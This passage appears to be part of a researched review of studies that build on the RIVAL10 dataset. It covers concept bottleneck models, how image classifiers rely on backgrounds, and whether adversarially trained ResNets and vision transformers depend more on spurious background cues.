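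Neuron 260 was the best match for tails, manes and beaks, but it responded less, on average, to images with tails or manes than to images without them. Its heat maps overlapped these parts in a few extreme images, but its activation was no use for detecting any of them. Neuron 1237 was the best match for the attributes metallic, rectangular, long and tall. The mask for each of these attributes covers the whole object, so a neuron whose heat map covers the object can match any of them.

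Moayeri et al. conclude that this kind of matching works only within a class, and add that some researchers consider that the normal way to do it. But the checks within a class are also limited. They measured where the heat map fell on images that have the attribute, not whether the neuron responds less when the attribute is missing. That test was hardly possible for floppy ears, because RIVAL10's dogs are all Labradors and golden retrievers, which have floppy ears, so there are no dogs with upright ears for comparison. Neuron 1448 might respond to the whole side of a retriever's head, which would be consistent with it also being the best match for ears in general.

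A neuron's top images are therefore a poor basis for naming it, because they come from the extreme end of its range and show little of its ordinary behaviour. Even within that range, the scatter plots for wheels and floppy ears showed no strong relation between how much a neuron responded and how well its heat map fitted the attribute. A name such as "wheel neuron" requires evidence that the neuron responds more to images with wheels than to similar images without them, across several classes.

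### How researchers use the attributes now

Since 2025, researchers have used RIVAL10 mostly to study explanations based on concepts, meaning properties that people can name. Many of these studies concern concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of concepts from an image and then predict the class from that list. For example, the explanation for a prediction of "deer" might be a high score for horns, which is misleading if that score came from the forest behind the animal.

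RIVAL10 makes this error measurable because it has a mask for the horns. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a bottleneck model that produces a heat map for each concept as part of its prediction, and compares these maps with the attribute masks. The model scored 44.6% on compact IoU, which divides the overlap by the area of the heat map alone, while the best rival scored 39.3%. On ordinary IoU, the rival was slightly ahead, with 17.1% against 16.2%. Compact IoU favours small maps, since a single bright pixel on the horns would score 100%, and the model's training encourages concise maps. The results suggest that more of the highlighted area falls on the right part, but that the maps don't cover that part any better. Maps for whole classes barely overlapped the objects in any of the models, with an IoU of at most 0.14%.

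*Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the masks to test whether a model could locate parts with a box. The paper's own model, which links each concept to particular image patches, scored 50.9 out of 100, compared with 43.8 for the next best model and 26.8 for the original type of bottleneck model. Part of that lead may come from the measuring method, because the other models' boxes came from GradCAM maps on a transformer, a combination that had given uneven results in the 2022 study.

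Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) also used the attributes, in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, to find out why a classifier makes mistakes. They examined an 18-layer ResNet that misclassified 163 RIVAL10 test images. They trained a linear map from the ResNet's features to CLIP's, so that CLIP could classify the ResNet's features. They kept the 145 images that CLIP classified correctly from its own features. They attributed an error to the ResNet's encoder, which produces the features, if CLIP misclassified the mapped features, and to its head, which assigns the class, if CLIP classified them correctly. This gave 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors.

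To check the method, the researchers deliberately damaged one part of the network at a time. When they damaged the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method can therefore locate large faults. The 61 errors it attributed to the encoder in the undamaged network are less certain, because the linear map is imperfect and a mistake in its translation would look like an encoder error.

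RIVAL10's attributes supplied the list of concepts that should matter for each class. The clearest differences between misclassified and correctly classified trucks often involved wheels and text. This seems to conflict with the claim that such attributes hardly matter to classifiers, but the finding is based on only 22 trucks and shows only an association.

Canizales and colleagues used RIVAL10's photographs and classes but not its attribute labels. Their explanations also included backgrounds. For some ship images, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. They named water as a spurious feature of ship images, as the GradCAM maps had suggested four years earlier.

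Bottleneck models also need to give stable answers when an image or its concepts change. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tests what happens when the predicted concept scores contain errors, with RIVAL10 as one of its datasets. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a bottleneck model with a standard classifier on generated images in which they switched attributes on or off. Both models were almost perfectly stable with RIVAL10's original ten classes. Differences appeared only after the researchers added five or ten more classes, some of them similar to the originals, and neither type of model was more robust throughout.

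## Do the findings hold on other images and newer models?

The RIVAL10 study used ten easy classes. Its most surprising result, that adversarially trained ResNets had low relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), came from only four such networks. Later in 2022, some of the same researchers looked for an explanation of this result and repeated the comparison with more models and harder images. Other researchers have since tested newer models with different methods.

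### Why adversarial training might increase background reliance

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied the question in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Core features determine the right answer, and spurious features only correlate with it. An attacker can change the features by up to a budget ε, and picks the change that makes the prediction worst.

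For a true value Y, features X and weights θ, the largest squared error the attacker can cause is

(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)².

The first term is the model's ordinary error, and the second is the most that the attacker can add to it. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights. ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in the dual of the norm that limits the attack, so the penalty differs between types of attack.

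Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value. Weights of (1, 0) use only the core feature, while weights of (0.5, 0.5) use both and predict almost equally well. The penalties, per unit of budget, are:

| Attack norm | How the penalty measures weights | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
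| l1 | Largest single weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under l1 and l2 attacks, the model gains by using the spurious feature too, because the attacker has to spread a limited budget over more features. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weights doesn't help, but using a spurious feature with larger values still can. If the spurious feature were always three times the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it alone would give the same prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and would cut the l-infinity penalty from 1 to 0.33.

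The paper's theorem averages the attacked error over normally distributed data. The result is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the model's mean squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. This function is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best weights. Moayeri and colleagues write that they prove an increase in reliance on spurious features, but the theorem establishes only the form of the loss.

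The evidence that reliance on spurious features grows with the attack budget ε comes from a simulation with two core and three spurious features. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε. Under l-infinity attacks, it rose only when the researchers scaled the spurious features up. Breaking the correlation between core and spurious features consistently harmed models that used all five features more than models that used only the core ones.

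The simulation assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. Objects and backgrounds fit this assumption fairly well, but a cue such as overall colour doesn't. A linear model is also far simpler than a ResNet, so the theory makes the RIVAL10 result plausible but doesn't show that ResNets behave this way for the same reason.

### Twenty adversarially trained ResNets

The same paper tested ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, each trained against l2 and l-infinity attacks at five budgets. The l2 budgets ran from 0.25 to 5, a wider range than in the RIVAL10 study.

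On ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, nine of the ten l2 models and five of the ten l-infinity models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ResNets when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The 50-layer network with an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. Lower general accuracy is unlikely to explain the larger gaps, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. The l2 network gets 56% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, compared with 76% for the ordinary version.

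In the second test, Waterbirds, a model must distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training images, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water, while half of the test images reverse this. All ten l2 models and six of the ten l-infinity models had a larger gap in accuracy between the two kinds of test image than the ordinary ResNets did. These models needed a new linear head trained on the biased images, so the head may have learned part of the bias. The ImageNet-9 test used the original heads, so it doesn't have this problem.

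RFS on RIVAL10 now fell as the l2 budget grew, whereas in the first study it had differed little between budgets of 1 and 3. The wider range of budgets may have made the trend easier to see. But larger budgets also lower clean accuracy, which moves RFS towards zero, so this trend is weaker evidence than the gaps on ImageNet-9.

Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in their own homes. Adversarially trained models lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their ImageNet scores would predict, but not on photographs with noise or blur over the whole image. The researchers attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking the usual correlations between objects and backgrounds. However, ObjectNet also varies the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so backgrounds may explain only part of the difference.

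Moayeri and colleagues found similar patterns in six more convolutional designs, such as VGG and DenseNet. Some versions of a wide ResNet adversarially trained with the l-infinity norm had smaller background gaps than the ordinary version, a result their theory doesn't explain. They did not test adversarially trained transformers.

A further experiment suggests that spurious features can make models less vulnerable to attack, at least when the features are as simple as a tint. Earlier work had assumed that such features make models more vulnerable. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green, so that the tint partly predicted the class, and trained 18-layer ResNets on them in the standard way. The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided that the test images kept the tint.

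### Fifteen classes with strong background cues

RIVAL10's classes are common objects that usually fill much of the picture. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues collected object masks for 15 ImageNet classes whose objects usually fill little of it, including ski, snorkel, seat belt, hockey puck and balance beam. For each class, the five features that contributed most to the prediction of an adversarially trained ResNet were all spurious.

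They tested a 50-layer ResNet and a small DeiT. RFS was often negative and generally much lower than on RIVAL10, with either the original or new heads. GradCAM heat maps also overlapped the objects less. In the RIVAL10 study, the heat maps and the noise test had produced different rankings of the models, but here both indicated that the same set of images was harder.

The researchers then removed the object by painting it grey, painting its whole bounding box grey or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. With its original head, the DeiT still chose the object's class more than half the time under all three methods, several times as often as it did for RIVAL10 classes. The background alone is often enough for the model to choose these classes. But a model that has to pick one of 1,000 classes for a snowy slope with the skis painted out may reasonably pick "ski", which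 doesn't show that it ignores skis when they are visible.

Standard ImageNet preprocessing crops each image to a central square, which complicates the noise test. The crop removes at most a quarter of any RIVAL10 object but sometimes removes a Hard ImageNet object completely. Noise on an object outside the crop can't lower accuracy, so these images lower RFS regardless of what the model has learned.

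For some classes, these results show more background reliance than RIVAL10 does, which counters the objection that its ten easy classes might have exaggerated the problem. However, the researchers chose the classes tested here because one network already relied on spurious features for them, so the results don't describe a typical ImageNet class.

They also ranked the training images in each class by how strongly spurious cues appeared, and classifiers were less accurate on images without the cues. This comparison uses ordinary photographs, without added noise or grey paint. Moayeri and other researchers later used the approach in *Spuriosity Rankings* to compare models on natural images, and found that bias varied more by class than by model. This supports the RIVAL10 study's finding of large differences between classes.

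### All 1,000 ImageNet classes

In the 2025 dissertation, Moayeri called hand-built benchmarks informative but costly. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), Singla, Moayeri and Feizi avoided much of the cost by taking masks from a neural network. For each class, they selected the five most important neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet and asked workers whether each responded to the object or to something else. The workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs to be core, meaning that the neuron responded to the object, and the other 630 to be spurious. Heat maps of the core neurons then served as masks for the important parts of the object.

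The Salient ImageNet-1M dataset has about 227,000 test images. Singla and colleagues added noise inside or outside the core region and computed relative core sensitivity (RCS), which has the same formula as RFS. Most of the 42 models they tested kept their original 1,000-class heads, but models trained without labels, such as SimCLR, received new ones. CLIP used written class names instead of an added head.

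The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, so transformers now appeared to rely more on spurious features. Adversarially trained ResNets averaged 0.38, compared with 0.44 for ordinary ResNets of the same sizes. The difference came entirely from networks with a budget of 3, since those with a budget of 1 scored about the same as ordinary ResNets.

The published accuracies can be used to check how much the errors a model makes without noise affect these scores. The last column below shows the difference between the two drops in accuracy divided by their sum, which removes those errors.

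| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop in points, noise outside core | Drop in points, noise on core | RCS | RCS without clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Robust ResNet, 50 layers, ε = 3 | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Robust ResNet, 18 layers, ε = 3 | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
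| SimCLR, 50 layers | 87.1% | 12.1 | 33.7 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| DeiT Small | 93.1% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

After this rough correction, adversarial training lowers the score of the 18-layer network but not that of the 50-layer one. Salient ImageNet-1M therefore adds little support for the RIVAL10 result, and the larger gaps on ImageNet-9 are better evidence. SimCLR's score is still low after the correction.

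Most of the difference between the DeiT and the 50-layer ResNet disappears too. Some other convolutional networks stay well ahead of the transformers, though, so clean errors explain only part of the reversed ranking. There are at least three other possible reasons for it:

- **Noise level.** This test used one level, 0.25, close to the second-lowest in the RIVAL10 study. Transformers sometimes scored below ResNets there too, and gained their advantage as the noise increased.
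- **Task.** Choosing among 1,000 classes requires finer distinctions than choosing among ten, and most models used their original heads instead of new ones.
- **Masks.** The core regions are those to which a ResNet responds. Noise placed there may harm other convolutional networks more than transformers, which could use different parts of the object.

The images came from ImageNet's training set, as did most of RIVAL10's. The safest conclusion is that neither design relies less on backgrounds than the other under all conditions.

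Other findings from the RIVAL10 study held up better. DeiTs again had lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) than plain ViTs of the same size, and larger patches again lowered RFS, from 0.27 to 0.18 for the Base ViT. CLIP transformers had the lowest RFS, 0.14 and 0.12, so the added linear head alone did not cause their low RFS.

The claim that contrastive training generally lowers foreground sensitivity may not hold for every network design. MoCo-v3, another contrastive method, scored 0.28 with a 50-layer ResNet, well below the ordinary network's 0.46. With a Base transformer, it scored 0.29, slightly above the plain ViT's 0.27.

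### Tests by other researchers

Bersch and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, to test 35 models. They erased the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They counted a background as closely related to an object if ten trained classifiers had similar final-layer weights for the object's class and the original photograph's class.

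Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the backgrounds least related to the object than on those most related to it. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. CLIP showed the same gap as the other models. Six representative models also named the right class for 13.3% of backgrounds with no object in them, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When the object appeared alone on a plain background, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. This fits the RIVAL10 study's conclusion that models on average depend more on the object but also use its surroundings.

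The decline depends on how one defines "related". Distances based on word meanings gave different curves, so the result applies to visual similarity as classifiers represent it. Some backgrounds, mostly human environments, made recognition easier as they became less related.

The researchers also looked inside a Base ViT and found errors in which many patches still favoured the object's class but the final prediction did not. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the model's top five. An unfamiliar background can therefore change the prediction even when the model still detects the object. The RIVAL10 study had suggested that transformers shift attention between regions, and this analysis shows that they don't always combine information from those regions well.

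CLIP lost more accuracy in a test with generated scenes. For *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting, such as beaches and kitchens. A Base CLIP transformer lost an average of 23.8 points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points, which is further evidence that the class matters.

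But Agarwal and colleagues warn against attributing the whole loss to background reliance. They hid groups of patches from the model to find the regions that supported each wrong answer. For the Base model, they traced 15.6% of errors to the background and 43.7% to confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape. This confusion affects any benchmark with many similar classes, including Salient ImageNet-1M and ImageNet-OOC1k. RIVAL10's ten dissimilar classes make its task easier but also leave less room for this confusion.

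The 18 CLIP variants in the same study also give mixed evidence on the effect of patch size. Among Base models trained on one large collection, 32-pixel patches raised the share of background errors from 14.2% to 23.6%, but OpenAI's original models showed no such increase on the same images.

DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, gives mixed results. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports background gaps on ImageNet-9 of 6.0 points for the Base version and 5.3 for the Large one, both larger than those of recent models trained only on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, however, a fine-tuned DINOv2 handled unusual backgrounds better than earlier methods designed to do so.

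Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on a version of Waterbirds with 200 species. It raised accuracy on ordinary images from 89.2% to 91.6% but lowered accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds from 76.6% to 68.4%. The same pretrained network can become more or less reliant on backgrounds depending on what it is trained on next. RFS scores obtained with a new head may likewise depend on that head's training.

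Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested diffusion classifiers, which the RIVAL10 study did not include. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a photograph, has an image generator predict that noise given each class name in turn, and picks the name that gives the smallest error. On 20 ImageNet classes, changing the background's colour lowered its accuracy from 91.4% to 76.8%, and changing the background's texture lowered it to 72.4%. An open version of CLIP with the same text encoder fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%, respectively. One likely reason is that the diffusion classifier adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large background counts for more than a small object.

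Changing the training images can also reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) did this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs during training and pasting them onto other backgrounds. ImageNet accuracy also rose by up to 6 points, although small models already trained with heavy augmentation gained nothing. DeiT was trained with other kinds of augmentation, so its low RFS doesn't mean that augmentation in general makes models depend on backgrounds.

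These outside studies support the general finding that classifiers use backgrounds and that how much they do so varies greatly by class. None of them repeated the RIVAL10 noise test or set out to compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, so the result on adversarial training still rests on the Maryland researchers' own work.
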